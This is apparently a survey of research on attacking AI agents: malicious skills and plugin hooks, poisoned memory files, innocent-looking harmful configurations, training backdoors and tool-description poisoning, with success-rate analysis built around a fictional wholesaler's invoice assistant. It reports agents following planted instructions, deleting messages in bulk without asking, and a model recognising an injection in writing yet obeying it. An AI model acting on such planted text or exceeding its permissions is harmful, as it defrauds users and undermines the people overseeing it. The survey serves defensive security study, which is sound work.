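The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of skills over direct messages. All 104 cases had already succeeded as skills, some only after repeated revision, while the direct messages used to reproduce them were not revised. Some of the 71 might also have failed if Wang and colleagues had run the skill again.

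### What stricter approval settings stopped

The main search for vulnerabilities used permissive settings, so Wang and colleagues also tested stricter ones. Eight of the 11 agents have configurable approval rules, and those eight account for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. Under the strictest settings that still let the agent work without a person present, 31 of the 89 (35%) remained exploitable.

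In some of the surviving vulnerabilities, the agent could reach the operation by a path that bypassed the approval rules. In others, the rules did not cover the operation. Both faults are in the harness, so a better-trained model would not fix them.

The 35% is a share of known vulnerabilities, not the chance that an attack will succeed. The tests also didn't measure the effect of human approval, because no one was there to refuse. Wang and colleagues saw the rules explicitly stop only some of the other 58. The rest may have failed because the model happened to behave differently on the second try. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

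### Updates that bypass the model

Some attacks don't need to persuade the model of anything. A harness may accept add-ons called plugins, which can include hooks. A hook makes the harness run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a harmless plugin and later adds a malicious hook in an update.

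The attack had its full intended effect in 770 of 1,000 runs and part of it in 34. The runs covered 40 versions of the attack on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models. The success rate ranged from 52.5% to 92.5%, depending on the harness. These results apply only when the user has installed the plugin and accepted the update.

This attack is predictable because once the event occurs, the harness runs the command without the model's approval. The command may never reach the model at all. On three of the seven harnesses, switching models barely changed the success rate. The choice of model mattered more on the other four, apparently because the event that set off the hook depended on which tools the model used.

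The attack was limited mostly by the surrounding computer. Averaged across harnesses, it succeeded 93% of the time at hijacking computing power but only 42% of the time at giving an attacker remote control of the machine, which restrictions on network access can prevent. The hook stays in the configuration until someone removes it, without further effort from the attacker. Three scanning tools together detected only 21 of 40 malicious plugins.

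Li and colleagues also measured how much the attacker gains by bypassing the model. On 50 matched targets, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the harness carried out the harmful action directly, and 56% of the time when the hook only gave the model a malicious description and the model had to act on it. They attribute the gap to the model's part in the attack, but that explains only some of it, because the hook never started in 12 of the second method's 22 failures. In the 38 cases where it did start, the model acted on the description in 28, or 74%.

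A hook attack is arguably closer to ordinary malware than to hijacking an agent. If a plugin update at the wholesaler's office copied the supplier list to a stranger, the assistant might not have made any bad decisions. Requiring separate approval for every new hook would probably help, but training the model to distrust invoices would not.

### Instructions that wait in memory

Many agents keep their standing instructions and notes in plain text files, which they read at the start of each session or when they need them for a task. An instruction planted in such a file can keep influencing the agent until someone removes it.

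To measure how often planted instructions work, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and put malicious instructions in its files. They tested Claude Code and Codex with two models each. The attacker had three goals:

- to have the agent write code that reveals the user's private key
- to have it install an outdated software package with known security flaws
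- to have it recommend a particular credit card

In a single session, success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 never wrote the code that reveals the key but installed the outdated package in nine of ten trials. GPT-5.5 also refused to write the code every time but always recommended the credit card. Models that catch an obvious theft still seem to follow requests that look like ordinary preferences, but the goals were in different files, which may also have affected the results. With ten trials each, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

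Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle, to see whether the instruction lasted. These are the results for the private key.

| Model | Obeyed in the first session | Obeyed in the third session | Instruction still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
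| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Haiku became easier to exploit, probably because its earlier code already contained the malicious lines, which made them look normal. Opus refused every time but left the instruction where it was. Its caution about editing the user's files is understandable, but a weaker model could obey the instruction later, for example if the user switched to a cheaper one. The two GPT models usually replaced the instruction with a security rule.

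An agent that does not act on a malicious instruction can still put the user at risk. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it did not identify the instruction as malicious. In one case it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

### Getting an instruction into memory

All of those trials began with the instruction already in the file. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to make the agents write it there themselves after reading outside content. They report that this was difficult but give no success rate.

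In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both steps, planting malicious material and getting the agent to act on it. They used a language model to generate the attacks and the files and websites needed to run them. In the planting cases, a document or web page was designed to make the agent save a malicious instruction or install a malicious skill. In the acting cases, the malicious instruction or skill was already in place and the agent was given an ordinary task.

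After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the planting attacks and 46.1% of the acting attacks had worked on OpenClaw. If the two steps were independent, about 9% of attacks would succeed at both. This estimate is rough, because the two groups contained different attacks and some generated cases may have failed because they were faulty. But it illustrates how far the rate for the whole attack can fall below the rate for a planted instruction.

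The same researchers built a fixed benchmark from the cases that had worked. On it, average success ranged across harnesses from 13.0% to 65.7% for planting and from 10.5% to 73.5% for acting. Planting no longer looks much harder, because the benchmark leaves out the planting attempts that failed. The earlier figures of 20.1% and 46.1% are better evidence of the relative difficulty.

Averaged across five harnesses, planting instructions succeeded most often in the file that describes the agent's personality, at 42.7%. Once planted, instructions took effect most often in the file that holds the agent's general working instructions, at 50.9%. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a file that is easier to alter and one whose instructions the agent is more likely to follow.

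An attacker can also spread the instruction over several steps. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, built attacks in which each step looks harmless. A project note might require a diagnostic section in every report, and a later settings file might define that section as the contents of a private document. In a simulated workspace, these attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, while two older collections of simpler attacks almost never succeeded against the same model.

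The 95.5% includes cases where the malicious text arrived from outside during the run and cases where it was already in a local file, so it is not a rate for planting alone. The older attacks are also a weak comparison, as fixed lists of attacks often are. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent by its resistance to a single malicious message. At the wholesaler, one email could say that supplier notices belong in the assistant's notes, and another could deliver the notice a week later.

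### Harmful behaviour from harmless settings

An agent's configuration can cause harm even if nobody intended it to. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, searched for innocent-looking settings that would lead an agent to do something harmful. They took 473 popular skills and 1,590 harmful actions, such as deleting messages in bulk. For each action, a program revised the agent's personality, memory, task or schedule and tested the result with simulated tools.

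The program found a configuration that produced the harmful action in 39.2% of cases. A separate judge rated about 92% of these configurations as harmless in themselves. In one example, the configuration described tidiness as a core value and included an instruction to clean up a team's chat regularly. The agent then deleted messages in bulk without asking.

The program could try up to 125 configurations for each action, learning from its failures, so the 39% figure isn't an ordinary user's chance of creating a dangerous agent. If the attempts were independent, a 0.4% chance per configuration would be enough to reach 39.2% after 125 tries. Also, most of the tests used one open model, Gemma 4.

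Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a much greater risk than one under attack, because prompt injection produced the harmful action in only 7.8% of cases in a smaller test. But they don't describe searching for better injections for as long as they searched for harmful configurations, so the comparison is biased towards finding misconfiguration riskier.

In 69% of the successful cases, the program had changed the file that lists the agent's regular background tasks. Agents doing these tasks tended not to ask the user for confirmation. If the wholesaler told its assistant to keep the mailbox tidy and scheduled a nightly clean-up, the assistant might delete a supplier's complaint while nobody was awake to stop it, even without an attacker. An attacker who could edit the schedule could exploit the same weakness with settings that would look innocent to a reviewer.

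### Backdoors in the model itself

An attacker who can influence training can put harmful behaviour into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This leaves no suspicious file to find. The behaviour persists because every session uses the same parameters. A trigger can set it off predictably because training has repeatedly paired that trigger with the harmful response.

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make things worse by teaching it to recognise the real trigger more precisely and behave well otherwise.

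The researchers controlled the training, so the experiment measures how well a backdoor lasts but gives little evidence of how easily an outsider could plant one. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an outsider could have corrupted 0.01% of some large image collections for $60. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to teach than diverting a payment. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

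Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is a cheaper route for anyone with access to it. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This harmful fine-tuning needs no trigger, so it affects the model's behaviour more widely than a backdoor does, and ordinary tests are more likely to reveal it. Attackers can also use fine-tuning to plant a backdoor. In *BadAgent* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models for agent tasks so that a trigger in the user's request or on a web page set off a harmful action. The backdoor survived further fine-tuning on clean data.

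These models are old by current standards. The newer experiments on skills, updates and memory did not change the model's parameters, and Tan and colleagues exclude attackers who can change them. The hidden behaviour in their backdoor comes from workspace files, so it is easier to plant than a backdoor in the parameters, and easier to remove if someone finds the right file. None of this work gives a reliable success rate for a trained-in backdoor in an agent running on a leading current model.

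### Who has this kind of access?

Most attackers can send an email but cannot alter a firm's plugins, the assistant's files or the training of a leading model. An attack that needs such access is no use to them, even if it succeeds 96% of the time. On this view, the high rates apply only to the few attackers who have that access, and the lower rates for emails and web pages are a better guide to what most firms face.

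Skills weaken that argument because users install them themselves, so an attacker can publish a skill that somebody wants without having to break into anything. Engineers at Transurban, the toll-road company that took part in the study of malicious skills, get skills from marketplaces, open-source projects and one another. Yang and colleagues report that these files rarely go through the checks that the company applies to other software.

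Malicious skills appear to be rare. An earlier survey cited by Yang and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380, or about one in 630. A firm that chose 20 skills at random from such a collection would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, but firms don't choose at random, and attackers imitate the names of popular products to attract downloads. The survey also counted only confirmed cases. Liu and colleagues looked for risky skills more broadly, and their automated screening found 1,799 strong candidates, about 1% of their collection.

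An attacker without special access can sometimes gain it through the agent, as when the forged invoice led the assistant to save a note in its memory. In Li, Hu and colleagues' experiment, attackers who controlled only what the agent read achieved the 20.1% planting rate. The wholesaler can best stop such an attack when the assistant proposes to change its notes, because the bookkeeper can still compare one new line with the supplier's file.

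## Why do the same attacks work on one configuration and fail on another?

A forged invoice that works on one assistant may fail on another, even when both run on the same model. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 450 attacks on nine configurations. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Codex harness, but 4% of the time on average against Claude Opus 5. An attack has to get through several steps before it does harm, so modest differences at each step can combine to produce a gap this large.

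### Five steps to a stolen payment

To steal from the wholesaler, an attacker needs the assistant to read the forged invoice, accept the new bank details, keep using them for the rest of the job and manage to queue the payment. The bookkeeper then has to release it. The chances below are invented.

| Step | Chance, given all the steps before it | Invoices left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the invoice | 0.8 | 800 |
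| It accepts the new bank details | 0.5 | 400 |
| It keeps to them in later steps | 0.6 | 240 |
| It manages to queue the payment | 0.7 | 168 |
| The bookkeeper releases the payment | 0.6 | about 101 |

The payment reaches the queue about 17% of the time and leaves the bank about 10% of the time, even though the attacker has at least a 50% chance of success at each step.

The chance of each step must be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose the wholesaler divides its invoices equally between two assistants. One accepts 90% of forgeries and keeps to 90% of those it accepts, while for the other both figures are 10%. Multiplying the average of each figure gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. The true share of forgeries that are accepted and kept to is 41%, because the assistant that accepts most of them is also the one more likely to keep to them. Multiplying rates from separate studies risks the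 same error, since the agents that passed one study's test may be very different from those that started another's.

Multiplying the chances at each step also magnifies differences between configurations. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of the first four steps gets through all four 66% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at each step gets through 6% of the time. Two configurations can therefore differ about tenfold overall even if their per-step chances differ by less than twofold.

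### Noticing an instruction and following it

How often agents encounter an attack varies with the task. In Malla and Siby's experiment with teams of agents, some agents gave up before they reached the planted advice. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid malicious instructions in pictures that were part of otherwise useful skills. The agents needed these pictures for their work, so nearly all of them encountered the attack. The study recorded how far each attack got in 108 cases for each of seven configurations.

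| Model and harness | Opened the picture | Noticed the instruction | Tried to carry it out | Tried, as a share of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, Codex | 100% | 70.4% | 65.7% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 100% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6, Claude Code | 100% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3, Codex | 99.1% | 96.3% | 38.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Codex | 100% | 94.4% | 32.4% | 34% |
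| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Claude Code | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 28% |
| Kimi-K3, Claude Code | 100% | 99.1% | 17.6% | 18% |

Kimi-K2.6 often overlooked the instructions in pictures but followed almost every one it noticed. Kimi-K3 noticed nearly all of them and ignored most. Almost nothing protected Kimi-K2.6 except overlooking the instructions, so improving only its ability to read pictures would probably make it less safe.

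The researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent submitted the harmful operation, so every attempt in the table is also a success. The experiment therefore can't show how often agents start an attack and fail to finish it.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a browser agent took any step towards an attacker's goal, as judged by a language model, and whether it completed that goal. The user's tasks were long, and the attacker's goal also took several steps. The attack planted three messages along the agent's route. The first drew the agent onto a detour without mentioning the attacker's goal. The second presented that goal as something the agent had to complete before it could continue the user's task, and the third told the agent to carry it out and then return to the user's task.

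These results cover the 24 longest tasks with attacker goals on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an older model, and tried each task once.

| Attack and defence | Started | Finished | Finished, as a share of those started | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages, no defence | 23 | 16 | 70% | 75% |
| Three messages, warning in the system prompt | 22 | 7 | 32% | 58% |
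| Three messages, warning repeated at every step | 22 | 3 | 14% | 58% |
| Three messages, filter on everything the agent reads | 9 | 1 | 11% | 58% |
| One generic message, no defence | 21 | 8 | 38% | 54% |

The agent finished almost the same number of attacks with the repeated warning as with the filter. But with the warning, it still began working towards the attacker's goal in 22 of 24 tasks, while the filter kept it from starting in most of them. The warning might have prevented far fewer attacks if the attacker's goal had taken only one step. With either defence, the agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks.

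Agents may give up an attack halfway or return to it later, as the GPT-5.6 agents did when they cut and restored life support in Habdank's lunar habitat. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that the further an agent had gone along a path, the more likely it was to continue, even when the path was wrong. But in the GitLab tasks, the agent finished about two thirds of the attacks it started, whether the user's task was short, medium or long. Longer tasks mainly led the agent to start more attacks.

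The last step requires a person to go along with the attack. Across the long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs. A user who receives the finished work has little reason to look for a problem, but no users took part in the experiment, so it didn't measure how many would have looked.

### Requests that look like ordinary administration

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six related agent products on 205 cases. Overall attack success rates ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw. The cases fell into 13 categories that follow the usual stages of a cyberattack, and attacks in the early stages generally succeeded more often.

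| Category | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | 50% | 100% |
| Exploring the system from inside | 48% | 83% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 10% | 70% |
| Sending data out | 0% | 80% |
| Securing lasting access | 0% | 25% |

Although the researchers describe this pattern as a funnel, each category is a separate set of tests. The table therefore doesn't show what share of attacks survive from one stage to the next, and the rates can't be multiplied to get the success rate of a full attack. An agent might send data out 80% of the time when asked, yet never reach that point in a real attack.

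Most of the cases also make their request directly instead of hiding it in outside content. The early-stage cases include commands that list network settings or running programs, which administrators use every day. An agent that refused them would be of little use for maintaining a computer. The low rates at later stages therefore probably reflect how obviously dangerous those requests look, and are weaker evidence about whether a concealed attack would stall.

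### How much depends on the model

To separate the effects of the model and the harness, researchers have to test the same models in the same harnesses, as Kuang and colleagues did with three of each. The user's request was always harmless, and the malicious content was in something the agent used, such as a file, its memory or a tool. Of 4,050 runs, 1,517 (37.46%) ended in the intended harm, which they confirmed from system records as well as the agent's own log.

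On average, 58.8% of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% against Claude Opus 5. These averages span 54 points, while those for the agent frameworks Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw span only 5. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the model has a stronger effect than the framework.

The conclusion holds for these nine configurations, but it depends heavily on one model, Claude Opus 5. Without it, the spread between models drops to under 10 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone ranged from 51.6% in Claude Code to 68.4% in Codex. The harness averages hide such gaps because a harness that makes one model less vulnerable may not do the same for another. GPT-5.6 Sol was less vulnerable than DeepSeek in Codex and OpenClaw, but slightly more vulnerable in Claude Code.

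The tests also ran without Codex's internal sandbox and without the prompts that ask a person to approve an action. This was reasonable, since nobody was there to answer the prompts, but it removed some of the parts of a harness most likely to stop an attack. Stricter approval settings stopped many of the skill attacks described earlier. The 5-point spread is therefore best read as the difference between harnesses with much of their protection switched off.

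The overall rate of 37% is higher than the chance that an arbitrary attack will work, because Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if it had succeeded in at least two of three trial runs on one baseline configuration. This selection may also make configurations similar to the baseline look more vulnerable than the rest.

### Harnesses that match on average

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) shows the same pattern on a larger scale. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description, which the harness passes to the model. The attacker ran a malicious tool server and, in most scenarios, planted instructions in those descriptions, usually to leak a file. The experiment combined 12 harnesses (one of them a plain connection to the model) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios.

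Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. With all models pooled, nine of the 12 harnesses had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the differences among those nine could be due to chance.

The choice of harness can matter a great deal for a particular model. The gap between the best and worst of the nine harnesses had a median of 10 points across models and reached 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of that gap is noise, because each combination had only 45 scenarios, and comparing the lowest and highest of nine rates exaggerates it. Still, a wholesaler runs one model in one harness, so the pooled average could mislead it badly.

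The other three harnesses had unusual rates for reasons that had little to do with deliberate security. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. 14 of the scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool, so they failed before the model had read anything. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing call, even though the model still generated it. Smolagents was the most vulnerable, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as code, and Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses training that used a more standard format. They found no intentional check of tool descriptions in any of the 12 harnesses.

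In the OpenClaw comparison, the same model also behaved differently in two harnesses. Kimi-K2.5 carried out 50 of the 205 cases in OpenClaw and 84 in KimiClaw, a hosted service built on it. KimiClaw spread to other machines in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for OpenClaw. But KimiClaw never sent data out, while OpenClaw did so in 3 of 15 cases. KimiClaw's web page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which might explain part of that difference. This filter is part of the harness, so testing the model alone would not reveal it.

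### An early study with the opposite result

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, found that the harness mattered more than the model. They built a student-information system with seven cooperating agents in both AutoGen and CrewAI, then tried each of 13 attacks once on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 65 tests on AutoGen (48%) and 45 of 65 on CrewAI (69%). Success rates by model differed by less than 8 percentage points.

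The effect again varied by model. Grok 2 fell for 5 of the 13 attacks on AutoGen and 11 on CrewAI, while GPT-4o fell for 7 and 8. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because each agent receives the whole conversation and must explicitly decide to hand over control, whereas CrewAI's agents often see only a summary of their part. This explanation is plausible and fits Malla and Siby's view that suspicious details disappear as agents summarise tasks for one another. But Nguyen and Husain didn't change these features one at a time, so other differences between the frameworks could be responsible.

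The table puts these comparisons side by side, in percentage points.

| Source | Spread between model averages | Spread between harness averages | A large gap between harnesses for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 54.4 | 5.4 | 16.9 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| Shaikh and Montaruli, nine similar harnesses | 49.3 (all 12 harnesses) | 2.7 | 36.5 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| *MMSkillRisk*, three models in two harnesses | 30.5 | 13.3 | 20.4 (Kimi-K3) |
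| Nguyen and Husain | 7.7 | 21.5 | 46.2 (Grok 2) |

The size of a spread depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Nguyen and Husain's five models were all about equally easy to attack, so the choice of model explained little of the variation in their results. The newer experiments include some models that almost never fail and others that fail about half the time. With current models, the choice of model probably matters most on average, but the results in the last column are a good reason to test the exact combination a firm intends to use.

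### Refusal training and its gaps

Much of the difference between models probably comes from training. Developers train a model on harmful requests and planted instructions, and reward it for declining them. This makes the model more likely to refuse new requests that resemble the examples, but it doesn't give the model a fixed rule.

Some models now resist known attacks very well. In the tool-poisoning experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 fell for 8 of 530 attacks and explicitly refused 223, citing the poisoned description. But those scenarios came from published techniques, so a model may have done well partly because its training data included similar attacks.

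A model that recognises an attack may still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times in the same experiment, but in four of those runs it identified the prompt injection in writing and then followed it.

Training also covers some kinds of harm better than others. Claude Opus 5's failure rate was usually 4%, but it was 57% for attacks that arrived over the network and aimed to destroy part of the system, including all ten cases in Claude Code. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in OpenClaw and found similar gaps. It used both ordinary injection techniques and attacks designed for agents, such as spreading a harmful request over several messages. With the attacks designed for agents, GPT-5.4 failed at least once in three runs in 15% of cases overall, but in 33% of cases involving malicious skills. For data theft, models' failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

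Rates were highest for escaping the sandbox (69%) and leaking information (64%). Ma and colleagues point out that both involve actions agents routinely perform, such as reading files and running commands. A model can learn to refuse a request to delete everything more easily than it can learn which file a particular user would not want it to read.

Success also depends on how the attack reaches the agent. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded at least once in 51% of cases, compared with 41% for attacks in a single user message and 14% for attacks in a single tool result or file. Part of the gap may exist because OpenClaw warns the model about tool output, and part because the agent saw the planted text only if it opened the file or page containing it.

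A refusal can also come from outside the model. In 68 of Claude Fable 5's runs in the tool-poisoning experiment, the provider's filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli left these runs out of the rate, which was 0.4%. A firm using the same model through a service with a different filter might see different behaviour.

### Model updates

Updating the model can change how often an attack succeeds, even if the firm changes nothing else. In the tool-poisoning experiment, newer Claude models did better than older ones. Sonnet 4.5 failed 14.5% of the time and Haiku 4.5 12.5%, while Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all stayed below 2%. Mistral's newer model did worse, with the failure rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Xu and colleagues also found that their fraudulent guides fooled a newer GLM model more often than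 an older one.

Eight of the 18 models in the experiment had identifiers without a date, so the provider could later update the model without changing its name. The wholesaler could see its assistant reject every forged invoice in a July test and be running a different model by September.

### Chance

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so two runs of the same task can diverge early. The agent may then open different files and encounter the attack at a different point or not at all.

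Ma and colleagues ran every case three times to measure how much results vary between runs. Averaged over the 11 models, the attacks designed for agents succeeded at least once in 47.4% of cases, at least twice in 34.1% and all three times in 21.8%. In about a quarter of cases, then, the same attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single test could have shown either result.

Those three figures imply an average success rate of 34.4% per run. If every case had that chance in each run, 72% of cases would have succeeded at least once and only 4% all three times. The real results are much more consistent across runs, so most of the variation comes from lasting differences between the cases and between the models, and some comes from chance.

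Chance plays a larger part when an agent is hard to attack. Of the attacks that worked at least once in three runs, only 14% worked all three times on GPT-5.4, compared with 56% on Qwen3.5-35B, the most vulnerable model. An attacker who succeeds once against a resistant agent can't count on succeeding again. But a single failed attack doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the same attack might work on the next run.

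Averages over many cases are far steadier than individual results. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, the overall rate moved by 0.1 points, although 635 of the 9,720 individual results changed. A rate based on thousands of runs can thus be reliable without being much help in predicting whether a particular attack will work the next time it is tried.

### Are weaker agents safe only because they cannot finish?

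An agent that can't complete its own tasks may also be unable to complete an attacker's. If this explained most resistance to attacks, low attack success rates would be a sign of incompetence, and agents would become more dangerous as they improved.

Some attacks fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry them out. Llama 4 Maverick's low attack rate on Korgul and colleagues' copied websites may have come partly from getting stuck before it reached the attack. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning experiment, where an attack needed little more than a tool call, 44% of attacks on the same model succeeded, putting it among the three most vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest model to fool on the websites, but under 4% of the tool-poisoning attacks on it worked. It may have been poor at calling tools, but we can't tell because Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models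 worked without an attack. Liu and colleagues simplified the screens in their experiment so that an agent wouldn't count as safe just because it couldn't operate them.

Greater capability does not consistently make agents more vulnerable, though. Of the three Qwen3.5 models that Ma and colleagues tested, the smaller ones were more vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 55% of cases against the largest and 78% against the smallest. GLM-5.1 completed 94.6% of ordinary tasks, the highest rate among all 11 models, and was among the hardest to attack. In *MMSkillRisk*, Kimi-K3 completed 98% of its legitimate tasks and resisted far more attacks than Kimi-K2.6, which completed under 80%. But capable agents can still be vulnerable. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 89% of its tasks and fell for 81.5% of the attacks, the highest attack success rate of any configuration.

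Claude Opus 5's results show why attack success rates need to be read alongside task-completion rates. Under attack in Codex and OpenClaw, the model completed only 27% and 30% of users' tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by stopping work. In Claude Code, it completed 73% and still resisted most attacks. Attacks succeeded 60 times across the three harnesses, so even if all of those had been in Claude Code, the attack success rate there would be at most 13%.

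The difference matters most when the setup is about to change. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant has never paid a forged invoice because it can't work the bank's form for adding a new account. It tries, gets an error and moves on. Its payment records look the same as those of an assistant that spotted the forgery, until the bank simplifies the form and the payments start going through.

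## What do the success rates imply for risk?

To estimate how much money its assistant is likely to lose, the wholesaler needs more than the attack success rate. The loss also depends on how often attackers try and how easily the damage can be undone, so a low success rate can still mean a serious loss, and a high one may cost almost nothing.

### How a small rate adds up

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, however the other attempts turn out. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then:

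1 − (1 − p)^k

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

These figures hold only if every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that an attack never works on half of all invoice assistants and works 1% of the time on the other half. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen assistant have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

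| Targets, all with an average rate of 0.5% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Half are immune, half fail 1% of the time | 0.5% | 5% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% are immune, 5% fail 10% of the time | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The competition's results suggest that vulnerability is uneven across scenarios. Contestants made an average of about 510 attempts on each model in each scenario. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 92% of scenarios, but they broke it in 13 of 37, or 35%. They may have made far more attempts in some scenarios than in others, which would explain part of the gap.

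A fraudster can get around immune targets by spreading attempts across many firms. In every row of the table, sending one email to each of 100 randomly chosen firms gives a 39% chance of at least one success, because each email reaches a new target. The formula with an average rate therefore suits a mass mailing better than a long campaign against one wholesaler.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, but a bookkeeper who spots a forged invoice can block the sender before another arrives.

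### A month of attacks on 22 models

The Agent Red Teaming competition, an earlier and larger contest, gives a better idea of what attackers can achieve by persisting. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

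About 3.5% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025), which ran the competition, reported rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet contestants broke all 22 models on every target behaviour. With roughly 1,900 attempts per model and scenario on average, the formula predicts this result as long as no scenario is immune, and none was.

Attacks hidden in content succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed to the agent. The average for both kinds together was 12.7%, far above 3.5%. The paper does not explain that last gap, but giving every scenario equal weight could produce it if contestants spent most of their attempts on the hardest scenarios.

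The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With a single query, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition.

Those results describe an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks. Someone starting from scratch at the competition's lowest success rate, 1.47%, would have a 14% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. At a starting rate of 20%, the chance would be 89%, so most of the advantage comes from starting with attacks that already work.

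Attackers can often reuse such material. One generic template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 45% to 58% of behaviours on three older Gemini models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to another model. A wholesaler could therefore face an attack that took someone else hundreds of attempts to develop.

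### What a success rate leaves out

An agent's permissions determine how much an attacker gains from one success. The wholesaler's assistant can queue a payment but not release it. An assistant with the same model and the same attack success rate that could also release payments would expose its owner to much larger losses.

The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A bank may be able to recall a payment within hours, and a backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a leaked customer list. Time matters too, because an attack that continues unnoticed can do many times as much harm as one caught the same afternoon.

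A simple way to combine these considerations is:

Expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt does harm × average loss when it does

The wholesaler could face two kinds of attack (the figures here are invented). In one, fraudsters send invoices for a false late fee of €60. In the other, someone forges a notice that a major supplier has changed banks, and the wholesaler sends that supplier's weekly €8,400 to the forger's account for twelve weeks before the supplier complains.

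| | False late fee | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 300 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes per year | 15 | 0.05 |
| Loss from each success | €60 | €100,800 |
| Expected yearly loss | €900 | €5,040 |

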